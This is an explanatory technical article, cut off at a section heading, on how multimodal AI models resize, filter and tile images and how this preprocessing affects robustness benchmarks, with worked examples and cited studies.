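# Input resolution, downsampling and image tiling as factors in the robustness of multimodal models

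## How an image reaches a multimodal model

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model (VLM) or multimodal large language model (MLLM), takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, answer questions about charts and search satellite pictures. The model rarely receives an image as the user supplied it. Software first decodes the file and resizes the image, and may also pad it, crop it or cut it into pieces. Everything done to the image before the model's own network reads it is called preprocessing.

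Preprocessing limits the computation each query needs, largely by discarding image detail. This complicates the study of robustness, which here means how well a model keeps its accuracy when blur, noise, compression or similar problems degrade the image. When a model gives a wrong answer about a poor photo, the error may come from the network or from the resizing before it, and the answer alone rarely shows which.

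### From file to answer

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes an image's route as a causal chain from preprocessing, through division into patches, a vision encoder and a projection step, to the language model. An example input is a JPEG photo 4000 pixels wide and 3000 pixels high.

First, a decoder turns the compressed image file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 36 million numbers in this case. Different decoders can produce different numbers from the same file. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, reports that accuracy drops when the deployed decoder differs from the one used in training.

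Next the software resizes the picture by resampling, which means computing the pixels of the new grid from those of the old one. The simplest method copies the nearest old pixel, while others blend several neighbours. Two software packages can give different results even for a method of the same name, as *SysNoise* points out.

The resized picture then goes to the vision encoder, the network that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers) for the language model. Most encoders today are Vision Transformers, a design introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder divides the picture into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into one vector. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels has N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 336 by 336 image with 14-pixel patches has 24 by 24, or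 576. The encoder adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each patch's vector to mark where the patch was in the picture. The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, which update each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others.

Many models then merge neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence. Finally, a projector, usually a very small network, converts the vectors into the language model's format. Each resulting vector is a visual token and covers one patch or several merged ones. The language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence to generate its answer.

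When vectors are merged, the number of tokens the language model receives no longer follows directly from the number of pixels the encoder reads. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model from 2023, passes on all 576 vectors, while InternVL3.5 compresses each two-by-two block into one (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Google's Gemma 3 uses averaging to reduce a 64-by-64 grid to 16 by 16 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

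| Model | Encoder input (pixels) | Patches | Merging | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (original) | 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 = 256 | none | 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 = 576 | none | 576 |
| InternVL3.5, one view | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 2 × 2 | 256 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 4 × 4 | 256 |

Gemma 3 and the original LLaVA both pass 256 image tokens to the language model, although Gemma 3's encoder reads sixteen times as many pixels. Detail can therefore be lost at two points. Resizing is a preprocessing step that removes detail before any network processes the image. Merging happens after preprocessing and compresses vectors that the encoder has already computed from the full patch grid.

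Not every current model has all these parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that has no vision encoder. It feeds squares of 48 by 48 pixels to the language model through a single matrix multiplication. The software still has to fit the image to a limited number of squares first.

### Why early inputs were small and square

Self-attention compares every vector with every other, so N vectors require about N² comparisons in each layer. A 336-pixel square would need nearly 13 billion comparisons if each pixel were a vector, but needs only about 332,000 when divided into 14-pixel patches. Doubling the side of an image still quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the comparisons by sixteen. At full size, the 4000 by 3000 photo would yield about 61,000 patches and require more than 11,000 times as many comparisons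 as the 336-pixel square.

The image tokens that the encoder passes on require further compute in the language model. With T text tokens and M image tokens, *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) gives the compute for attention as proportional to (T + M)² = T² + 2TM + M², in which the M² term dominates because images usually supply most of the sequence. For a 50-token question about a 576-token image, M² accounts for about 85% of that compute.

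These demands strongly constrained CLIP, the encoder that many early multimodal models used. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. Their largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors with an input of 224 pixels. They then trained it for one more pass over the data at 336 pixels, and this version performed best. A small image was probably adequate for the matching task, since captions tend to name the main subject of a picture and seldom mention its small print.

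Position embeddings tie a trained encoder to the image size it was trained on. An encoder trained on a 16 by 16 grid of patches learns 256 position embeddings, but a 336-pixel input needs 320 more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolated the missing embeddings from the learned ones and trained further at the larger size. A team that wanted to use CLIP without further training could more simply resize every image to the encoder's training size.

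*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the input resolution of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Shikra and IDEFICS as 224 pixels and that of Qwen-VL as 448. The paper's own model, LLaVA-1.5, moved from 224 to 336 pixels, the highest resolution available for CLIP, its image encoder. Training took about twice as long. The change of encoder had little effect on benchmark scores. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 50.3% to 51.4%, and the score on MM-Vet, a broader test of conversation about images, fell from 30.8 to 30.3. Results like these gave developers little reason to worry about the detail lost at low resolution.

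Liu and colleagues noticed that their model hallucinated fewer details when they raised the input resolution to 448 pixels. They suggested that a model learns to hallucinate when its training descriptions mention things too small to be visible in its input, but they did not isolate this cause in a controlled test. If they are right, preprocessing during training also affects how the model behaves later, so the model's faults cannot be fully separated from those of its preprocessing.

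### A sign in a large photo

Suppose the 4000 by 3000 photo shows a street with a sign whose letters are 30 pixels tall. A person can easily read the sign at full size. LLaVA-1.5 pads the photo to a square and resizes the result to 336 by 336 pixels. The scale factor is 336/4000 = 0.084, so the photo itself shrinks to 336 by 252 pixels and blank padding fills the rest. Of the 576 patches, 144 contain only padding.

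The letters shrink to 30 × 0.084, or about 2.5 pixels. One 14-pixel patch now covers roughly 167 by 167 pixels of the original, enough for several letters or a short word. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked seven recent models to read random five-character codes in sharp black print. On the smallest canvas, 1024 by 768 pixels, the models read half the codes correctly once capitals were roughly 4 to 5 pixels tall. The sign's letters are well below that size, and a photographed sign is harder to read than clean print.

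Current services keep far more of such a photo. For example, newer Claude models reduce it to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which leaves the letters almost 17 pixels tall. Shrinking can still remove smaller details, or details in larger images. Vohra and Xu observe that a user who does not know a service's rules still "cannot tell" whether the model or the shrinking caused a wrong answer.

### Fixed, tiled and native inputs

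Multimodal models now use three designs for handling image size. A fixed-resolution model, such as LLaVA-1.5, resizes every image to one size. A tiling model cuts a large image into tiles that match the encoder's input size, encodes each tile separately and usually adds an overview, a shrunken copy of the whole image. A native-resolution model encodes an image at or near its own size, so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

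The fixed design lasted well beyond 2023. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels and reports that this leads to "unreadable text, or small objects disappearing" in large or elongated images. The developers added an optional step that cuts such images into crops. Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4, instead keeps the approximate proportions of the image and resizes it to fit a token budget, the maximum number of visual tokens allowed for one image, which can be set from 70 to 1,120. Each token covers 48 by 48 pixels. Under the published resizing rule, the street photo at the highest budget becomes 1824 by 1344 pixels and 1,064 tokens, with letters about 13 pixels tall. At the lowest budget, it becomes 432 by 336 pixels and 63 tokens, and the letters are again little more than 3 pixels tall.

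A model's design affects how fast its token count grows with image size. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) resized the same test images to a range of preset sizes. They found that the token count changed little for the InternVL family, which splits images into tiles, but rose substantially for the QwenVL family, which processes images near their native resolution.

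Readers cannot always tell from a model's name which design a study tested. *ERASE* (2026) describes InternVL3 as a tiling model, whereas *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) lists it among models that resize every image to one internal size. The papers probably differ because users can restrict tiling to a single view. This setting matters for robustness research because it determines how many pixels of a degraded image reach the encoder.

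### Corruption, severity and the drop in accuracy

A corruption is a natural or accidental degradation of an image, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression. Robustness tests apply corruptions artificially at graded strengths, called severities. The template for these tests is ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each to photos from the ImageNet collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions of this kind. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst case, a small change that an attacker designs against one particular model.

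Accuracy on corrupted images is hard to interpret without accuracy on clean ones. For each type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. AlexNet scores 100 on this scale and the newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, where lower is better. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), and when they subtracted each network's clean error first, it showed no improvement over AlexNet. Its lower score came from being better at recognising objects in general, rather than from greater robustness to corruption.

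Benchmarks for multimodal models mostly report the drop in accuracy as a simple difference. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) defines it as clean accuracy minus accuracy under a given corruption and severity, in percentage points. It also runs each test without the image to measure how much accuracy a model could lose. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points on MMBench, which relies heavily on the picture, but by only 7 to 17 points on MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge. A small drop under corruption on MMMU-Pro may therefore mean only that the picture mattered little to the answers.

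Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by about 8 points and a severe loss of brightness lowered them by less than 2, while the largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. They conclude that current models are "spatially fragile". But the test corrupts each image before the model's own software resizes it, so the drops reflect both the preprocessing and the network that follows.

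The street sign shows how a robustness score based on the drop in accuracy can mislead. If a slight blur spreads each point of the photo over five pixels, it covers less than half a pixel after the photo is reduced to 336 pixels. The letters are illegible at that size even without the blur, so the model fails on both the clean and the blurred photo, and the benchmark records no drop. A model that receives the letters at 17 pixels can read the clean sign but may miss the blurred one, in which case it gets a worse robustness score despite having better input.

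Accuracy can also fall when the image isn't corrupted. Google DeepMind tested its largest Gemma 4 model with token budgets of 1,120 and 280, changing only the size of the input. At the smaller budget, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.8% on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about text-heavy graphics, and by about one point on MMMU-Pro.

So a measured drop in performance does not show whether the model failed to perceive the image it received or preprocessing changed the image beforehand. Perception failures call for better training, but users can often fix preprocessing losses by sending a crop or choosing a larger token budget.

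## What shrinking an image removes

The letters on the street sign became illegible when the photo shrank to 336 pixels across. This kind of loss depends on the scale factor, which sets the finest detail the new image can hold, and on the filter, the rule for computing new pixels from old ones. The filter determines whether finer detail fades out or turns into a false pattern.

### Resampling as a weighted average

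Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted average of pixels in the original. Along one row, new pixel j has the value

y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i

where the x_i are the original pixel values and the weights for each new pixel add up to 1. Software usually runs this calculation along the rows and then along the columns. The simplest averaging filter is the box. When an image shrinks to half its width and height, a box filter sets each new pixel to the plain mean of a two-by-two block. Four numbers become one, so many different blocks give the same result. For example, four mid-grey pixels have the same mean as two black and two white ones.

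The loss grows with the square of the scale factor. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the street photo by a factor of 11.9 in each direction, so each new pixel replaces about 142 original ones.

### The sampling limit

A striped pattern needs at least two pixels per period, one for the dark stripe and one for the light. When an image is shrunk by a factor of k, each new pixel covers k old ones in each direction, so the new image cannot represent stripes with a period under 2k original pixels. This is called the Nyquist limit.

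Small letters are short stripe patterns. A capital E has three horizontal bars with two gaps between them, so an E 30 pixels tall on the street sign has five bands of about 6 pixels each. One bar and one gap make a period of 12 pixels. The bars stay distinct only if shrinking leaves at least two pixels per period, so k can be at most 6. Newer Claude models shrink the photo by a factor of 1.8, which leaves 6.6 pixels per period. Gemma 4 at its lowest token budget leaves 1.3 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 leaves 1.0, too few to keep the bars distinct.

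By the same reasoning, an E needs a height of about 5 pixels, one for each of its three horizontal strokes and the two gaps between them. This is close to the 4 to 5 pixels at which the models Vohra and Xu tested read half of the codes. Some letters may still be readable below this height, because letters such as L have fewer strokes and grey levels can preserve some trace of merged strokes.

The loss can also be expressed as an amount of blur. In *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur*, Arslan, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) shrank images by a factor m, enlarged them again and compared the results with blurred originals. The closest match was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about m/2 pixels. The images came from two small sets of face photos and TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday pictures. If the relation also holds for a factor of 11.9, LLaVA-1.5 receives roughly what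 would remain after a blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, which is the thickness of one bar of the E.

### Aliasing and the choice of filter

When detail is too fine for the smaller image's pixel grid, shrinking can turn it into a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. For example, if an image has alternating dark and light stripes, each 6 pixels wide, software might shrink it tenfold by keeping every tenth pixel. Counting from the start of a dark stripe, the samples at positions 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are dark, light, light, light, dark and dark, and the sequence then repeats. The small image shows clean stripes with a period of 6 new pixels, equal to 60 original ones, although the true period is 12. Aliasing can do more harm than blur because a model has no direct way to distinguish the false stripes from real ones.

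Averaging before sampling weakens the false pattern. With a box filter ten pixels wide, the same stripes become three pixels that are 60% dark followed by three that are 40% dark. The false stripes remain, but with a fifth of their former contrast. An ideal filter would remove all detail beyond the limit and leave the rest untouched, but it would have to be infinitely wide. Practical filters approximate it with different trade-offs. *Concepts*, part of the manual for the widely used Python imaging library Pillow, gives them star ratings for downscaling quality.

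| Filter | Weights | Pixels read per side in a 12-fold shrink, with antialiasing | Pillow's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | all weight on one pixel | 1 | no stars |
| Box (area) | equal within the block | 12 | 1 |
| Bilinear | fall in a straight line with distance | 24 | 1 |
| Bicubic | follow a cubic curve, partly negative | 48 | 3 |
| Lanczos | follow a truncated version of the ideal filter | 72 | 4 |

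The widths in the table assume antialiasing, which stretches the filter in proportion to the scale factor. Without it, a bilinear filter uses two pixels per side and a bicubic filter four, however much the image shrinks. For the street photo at 336 pixels, an unstretched bilinear filter would use only 4 of the roughly 142 pixels in each block, so it would behave much like the nearest filter. The bars of the E could merge into a solid block or vanish, depending on where the grid fell, whereas with antialiasing they blend into grey.

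The bicubic weights come from a short formula. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a paper on training image encoders, gives it as follows, where t is the distance between an old pixel and the new pixel's centre:

- w(t) = 1.5|t|³ − 2.5|t|² + 1, for |t| up to 1
- w(t) = −0.5|t|³ + 2.5|t|² − 4|t| + 2, for |t| between 1 and 2
- w(t) = 0 beyond that.

When software shrinks an image twofold with antialiasing, it measures t in units of two old pixels. Each new pixel then combines eight old ones per row, with weights of −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, each divided by 256. The negative weights keep edges sharper than plain averaging would.

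### Same resize, different pixels

Software libraries differ in whether they stretch the filter when shrinking an image. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same pictures with several popular libraries. Pillow stretched its filters, but OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not by default, and a circle reduced eightfold with those defaults came out visibly jagged.

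Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of different resizing functions with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a neural network extracts from them. Identical sets score 0. They shrank one set of face photos from 1024 to 299 pixels with different functions and compared each version with Pillow's bicubic result. Pillow's bilinear filter gave an FID of 0.64, while the bilinear functions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, nominally the same operation, gave 4.34 and 4.36. Nearest-neighbor resizing gave 7.43. Competing image generators at the time typically differed by less than one point on these photos, so changing the library could outweigh the differences researchers were trying to measure. In some comparisons, it also changed which version of a generator scored best.

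Developers have since closed part of this gap. Older PyTorch documentation for *Resize* warned that the mismatch with Pillow could cause "significant differences in the performance of a network". Since version 0.17, PyTorch's image library, torchvision, has applied antialiasing by default for bilinear and bicubic resizing. But the same preprocessing steps can still produce different pixels in different software. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, lists crop offsets, padding, interpolation and arithmetic among the remaining differences.

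Differences in resizing also affect current multimodal models. According to *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026), deployed models typically keep the preprocessing used in pretraining to avoid losing accuracy. However, the installed software can change that preprocessing. Hugging Face's Transformers library for running open models resizes images with torchvision if it is installed and with Pillow otherwise, according to the company's guide *Image processors*. The library keeps the Pillow version for older models partly so that users can reproduce the original outputs exactly. A few older models, including Idefics3 and SmolVLM, are meant to use Lanczos resizing, but older versions of torchvision substitute bicubic.

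Mistakes in resizing code can go unnoticed because the model still produces answers. *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor* (ydshieh) corrected one such case, in which SmolVLM's video processor ignored the requested filter after the code was reorganised and silently used bilinear interpolation.

It is unclear how much any of this reduces accuracy. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how the choice of resizing library or filter changes a multimodal model's answers. *SysNoise* compared up to 11 resize methods from Pillow and OpenCV in 2023, but on earlier kinds of vision model.

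The closest recent evidence comes from *PixelBench* (2026), which reduced 100 images to between 16 and 64 pixels per side and to eight colours, then counted how many small versions still matched their originals among the 100. At 64 pixels, the nearest-neighbour filter scored 62%, and bicubic and Lanczos each scored 64%. At 16 pixels, all three scored 9% or 10%. Size mattered far more than the filter in this test. The result may not carry over to small print, because matching whole pictures depends mainly on coarse shapes and colours. The reduction to eight colours may also have hidden differences between the filters.

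### Different images that become identical

Shrinking an image can completely remove a visible difference. For example, a twofold box filter averages neighbouring pixels. If two neighbouring pixels both have the value 120, raising one by 20 and lowering the other by 20 leaves their average at 120. Any equal and opposite changes cancel exactly, as long as both pixels stay within range. Repeated across part of an image, these changes form stripes that a person can see at full size but that are absent from the smaller version.

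*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but become the same tensor, the array of numbers passed to the vision encoder. One image might contain two marks and the other three. Most of the pairs had to become identical after bicubic resizing. When the image is downsampled by a factor of two, the offsets 1, −3, 3 and −1 leave the result unchanged. The new pixel centred on this pattern weights the four offsets by 29, 111, 111 and 29, so the total change is 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. For the next new pixel to the right, the weights are −3, −9, 29 and 111, and the change is −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. The changes also cancel in the remaining pixels.

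The cancellation has to be exact, because even a tiny difference might let some model tell the images apart. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried 72 patterns computed with ordinary decimals and rounded to whole pixel values. About 1% of the resized values still differed, and none of the 72 produced identical tensors.

When two images produce identical input tensors, a theorem in the paper shows that a model cannot tell them apart. Suppose the model must accept or reject a statement that is true of the first image and false of the second. If it accepts the statement with probability p for the first image, it must do the same for the second, because it receives the same input. It is therefore correct with probability p on the first image and 1 − p on the second, so its average accuracy is exactly one half. Longer reasoning, an instruction to look again or a vote over many answers cannot change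 this, since each starts from the same tensor. The theorem assumes that the model receives the same question for both images and has no other access to the original pixels. It does not cover a model that also receives a higher-resolution crop, because the crop supplies new visual information.

As the theory predicted, all 15 pairs built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and all 10 built for LLaVA-1.5-7B produced identical tensors in the experiments. On the 18 pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues scored with these two models, the gap between the raw scores behind the two decisions was exactly zero. The gap was nonzero for all 18 control pairs, whose patterns did not cancel. A third model, VisualPRM-8B, receives nine tiles and a shrunken overview, so a pattern has to cancel at two scale factors at once. The patterns in all 20 pairs built for it did.

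The paper also audits 20 configurations, each combining a released model's bicubic resize with a particular input and output size. The construction works for the 17 with whole-number scale factors (2, 3, 4 or 6) and fails for the three with factors of 1.5 or 2.5. Cancelling patterns also exist at those fractional factors, but they require pixel offsets too large for an 8-bit image. Two 8-bit pixels can differ by at most 255, and a factor of 1.5 would require an offset of at least 28 billion. Four of the 20 configurations use sizes that the model's software does not choose by default, so their results are not evidence about the model's normal operation.

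Even Lanczos, the filter Pillow rates highest, allows the construction at downsampling factors of 6 and 8, though not at 2 and 3. Attackers have also exploited scaling, for instance by hiding content in a large image so that it appears only after software shrinks the image.

These failures are hard to recognise from the model's behaviour. In another test, Cakiroglu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence to decide whether to stop or use more computation. This rule sent all 80 certified pairs to further reasoning, which could not improve the results. A higher-resolution crop of the image's centre improved the result on 13 pairs, left it unchanged on 60 and worsened it on 7. The crop was the same whatever the question, so it could miss the marks needed to answer it.

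### Partial loss in ordinary images

Exact collisions are constructed cases. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 200 natural images from benchmarks, and none had a native size that gave a whole-number scale factor. They resized the images to 896 by 896 pixels to create a factor of two, and could then build pairs with identical tensors from 48 of them at the contrast used in the main experiments. Only 8 of those 48 had clearly legible marks. Saving a constructed image as a JPEG can break the exact match. The pairs show that total loss is possible, but not that it is common, and the study does not measure how often lost detail causes errors on ordinary images.

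Ordinary resizing usually removes only part of the evidence in an image. Schild and de Melo resized benchmark images with a bicubic filter and had people review a random sample. The reviewers sometimes noticed mild blur but rarely found that it had changed information needed for the task. This suggests that much of what resizing removes is irrelevant to typical benchmark questions, but it is weak evidence that resizing is safe for questions that depend on a small detail.

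*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) presented models with questions rendered as images. Most models kept their accuracy when the images shrank to half size, but accuracy fell sharply at smaller sizes. The sampling limit would produce this kind of threshold, since shrinking text has little effect until the strokes of the letters approach the width of a pixel.

When an image is shrunk, an object's colour can remain visible after its shape is lost. In an example from Vohra and Xu, a drone photo of a parking lot is 8000 by 6000 pixels and one car is 20 pixels wide. Newer Claude models receive the car at about 6 pixels wide, which is probably enough to show its colour but not the lettering on its door. At LLaVA-1.5's input resolution of 336 pixels, the car would be less than one pixel wide and its colour would mix with that of the ground.

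Removing fine detail can help models read an image. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) tested models on text that was hidden by a fine texture but that people could read by squinting. Smoothing away the finest detail, with the number of visual tokens unchanged, raised the models' score for matching the correct text from 26.4 to 39.3. Reducing the input to 64 tokens gave a score of only 29.2, but stronger smoothing at the same 64 tokens gave 67.0. The texture evidently caused much of the difficulty, although the experiment could not fully separate its effect from that of the token count.

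## How tiling works and where it breaks

An image split into several tiles shrinks less than one that has to fit a single encoder input. In *MM1.5*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit in a 3-billion-parameter Apple model by replacing a single 672-pixel view with four tiles and an overview. The average score on text-heavy benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 57.7, while the average on knowledge benchmarks barely changed, from 53.6 to 53.8. The change also multiplied the number of visual tokens by five.

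### From image to tiles

Most tiling models follow roughly these steps:

1. List the allowed grids, such as 2 by 2 or 4 by 1 tiles.
2. Choose the grid that best fits the image's shape and size.
3. Resize the image to fill the grid, either by stretching it or by keeping its shape and padding the rest.
4. Cut the result into tiles of the encoder's input size.
5. Run the encoder on each tile separately.
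6. Shrink the whole image to the size of one tile and encode this overview too.
7. Join all the tokens into one sequence, sometimes with marks for rows or positions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, describe an influential version of these steps for InternVL 1.5. Its tiles are 448 pixels on a side and yield 256 tokens each. In training the model uses 1 to 12 tiles, which allows 35 grids. For an image of width W and height H, the software picks the grid of i columns and j rows that minimises

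|W/H − i/j|

and stretches the image to fit it exactly. If several grids have the same proportions, the software prefers one with no more than twice the image's area.

For example, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels has an aspect ratio of 1.78. The nearest allowed ratio is 2, which both a 2 by 1 and a 4 by 2 grid provide. The larger grid is smaller than the screenshot, so the software uses it and resizes the screenshot to 1792 by 896 pixels. The width shrinks by a factor of 0.93 and the height by 0.83, so a circle becomes an ellipse 12.5% wider than it is tall. The overview distorts shapes much more because it squeezes the whole screenshot into a 448-pixel square, where the same circle is 56% as wide as it is tall. Eight tiles and one overview give 9 × 256 = 2,304 visual tokens.

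### Stretching or padding

Other models keep the image's proportions and pad the empty part of the grid. The LLaVA-NeXT announcement (LLaVA, 2024) lists seven grids of 336-pixel tiles for this successor to LLaVA-1.5: 2 by 2, and single rows or columns of two, three or four. The software chooses the grid that preserves the most original pixels and breaks ties by choosing the one with the least wasted space.

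MM1.5 applies a similar idea to more grids. Its final version allows any grid of four to nine tiles, each r = 672 pixels on a side. If some grids can hold the image without shrinking it, the software chooses the one with the least padding, which for n_h rows and n_w columns is

n_h n_w r² − h_g w_g

where h_g and w_g are the height and width of the image after it is resized to fit the grid. If no grid is large enough, the software picks the one that loses the least resolution.

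*TokenPacker* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) scores each possible grid by adding the share of the grid that the image fills to 0.1 times a measure of how closely the grid's size matches the image's. It then uses the grid with the highest score.

These rules treat the 4000 by 3000 street photo from the earlier sections quite differently:

| Model | Grid (columns × rows) | Photo after resizing | Padding | Height of the sign's letters | Visual tokens |
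|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2 × 2 | 672 × 504 | a quarter of the grid | 5 pixels | up to 2,880 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 4 × 3 | 1792 × 1344 | none | 13 pixels | 3,328 |
| MM1.5 | 3 × 3 | 2016 × 1512 | a quarter of the grid | 15 pixels | 1,440 |

MM1.5 keeps the letters largest and still uses the fewest tokens, because it compresses each 672-pixel tile to 144 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT uses twice as many tokens, and its letters barely reach the sampling limit. InternVL's resizing doesn't distort the photo here, because the photo's proportions exactly match a 4 by 3 grid.

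### Small images

InternVL chooses a tile grid by the image's aspect ratio and uses the image's size only to break ties. A 400 by 300 thumbnail of the street photo has the same proportions as the original, so it also gets 12 tiles. The software enlarges it about 4.5 times in each direction, and the model uses 3,328 tokens to represent it. This brings the sign's letters from 3 pixels tall back to 13 pixels, but it cannot restore the strokes lost in the thumbnail. A 300 by 300 image fits several grids equally well, and the tie rule assigns it one tile and 256 tokens.

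This explains why InternVL's token count changed so little when Zhao and colleagues resized the same images. It also means two test images with equal token counts may contain very different amounts of real detail.

The padding rules don't avoid the problem. LLaVA-NeXT has no single-tile grid, so it spreads even a thumbnail over at least two tiles, and MM1.5's final version uses at least four. Small changes in an image's size or shape can also switch the grid. *LLaVA-UHD* suggests that such switches may cause abrupt changes in answers from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model.

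### Overviews and position marks

The encoder processes each tile separately and reuses the same position embeddings, so the top left patch of every tile has the same position code. The language model has to infer how the tiles fit together from the order of the tokens.

That order separates neighbouring parts of the image. InternVL turns each tile into a 16 by 16 block of tokens and sends them row by row. The last token in the first tile's top row is number 16 in the sequence, while the token for the area immediately to its right, the first in the next tile, is number 257.

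Models differ in how clearly their input marks the arrangement of tiles. InternVL 2.5 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*) puts one pair of markers around the whole image and nothing between the tiles. A 4 by 2 grid and a 2 by 4 grid both produce 2,304 tokens, and the overview is square in both cases, so the language model must work out the arrangement from the picture's content. TokenPacker instead inserts a comma between tiles and a line break after each row.

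In the MM1.5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested tiles with no marks, with separators of this kind, and with a numbered index giving each tile's row and column. Average scores were 62.5, 62.5 and 62.4. Separators added about one point on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, and the index added 0.8 points on tasks that involve locating objects. Putting the overview after the tiles rather than before them raised the average from 62.5 to 62.8. Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so an overview at the end can draw on every tile. Differences this small could be noise, but the similar averages with and without marks suggest that a model can learn a regular layout without them.

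A model can lose accuracy in locating objects when its tile grids differ from those used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained one model only on grids of four tiles, then allowed one to nine tiles at test time. Its score on locating objects fell from 74.0 to 24.5, although its average on text-heavy benchmarks rose slightly. Allowing four to nine tiles left the locating score at 74.0, so the smaller grids caused the drop. The model had learned to convert positions within a tile into positions in the whole image, and that conversion failed on the smaller grids. A model trained on one to nine tiles scored 71.5. A user who changes the tile limits of a released model may therefore find that it reads text as well as before but locates objects less accurately.

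### Words and objects cut at seams

Tile boundaries don't depend on the image's content. In the 1920 by 1080 screenshot, InternVL's vertical seams fall at 480, 960 and 1440 pixels from the left, and one horizontal seam runs across the middle. If words 60 pixels wide and 20 pixels high were scattered evenly over the screen, a seam would cut about 11% of them. The horizontal seam can split a whole line of text lengthwise, leaving the tops of the letters in one tile and the bottoms in another.

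Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) named this the "semantic sawtooth effect" in *Mini-Monkey*. They distinguish seams that make an object ambiguous from seams that change a word's meaning. For example, a guinea pig's nose can look like a monkey's when a seam isolates it, and "breakdown" can be cut into "break" and "down". The overview shows the whole word, but in the screenshot example the word is less than a quarter of its original width and probably unreadable.

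Overlapping the tiles seems an obvious repair. A word that one tile cuts may then be complete in the next, provided it is no wider than the overlap. Longer words and large objects stay cut, and everything in the overlap appears twice, which can lead a model to describe things that are not there. Huang and colleagues tried it on InternVL2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and scores fell:

| Method | TextVQA | OCRBench | POPE |
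|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tiles | 73.4 | 784 | 85.2 |
| Overlapping tiles | 70.6 | 758 | 83.5 |
| Image pyramid, no further training | 75.2 | 800 | 86.7 |
| Image pyramid, with further training | 76.0 | 806 | 88.0 |

TextVQA contains questions about text in everyday photos, OCRBench tests text reading more broadly, and POPE measures whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. The original model was trained on tiles without overlap, so the unfamiliar layout may explain part of the decline.

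Mini-Monkey's own remedy is an image pyramid, which cuts the image twice, with a fine grid and a coarser one whose seams fall elsewhere, and adds the usual overview. For the street photo, the fine grid would be 4 by 3 and the coarse one 3 by 2. The fine grid's vertical seams lie at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the width, and the coarse grid's at one third and two thirds. A small word cut by one grid is then usually whole in the other, and larger and more legible than in the overview. The pyramid uses 19 views instead of 13, or 4,864 tokens instead of 3,328.

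Extra tiles alone do not explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues raised the ordinary model's tile count from 18 to 48, its TextVQA score stayed near 74 and its OCRBench score fell from 782 to 767. Further training without the pyramid did not help either, leaving TextVQA at 73.3.

They also argue that small models are affected most, and give an example where InternVL2-26B answered correctly despite a cut word while the 2B model failed. Their benchmark results do not clearly support this. The pyramid improved TextVQA scores by 1.8 points for the 1B model, 2.6 for the 2B model and 1.9 for the 8B model, so the gain did not shrink steadily as model size increased.

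### Letting tiles exchange information

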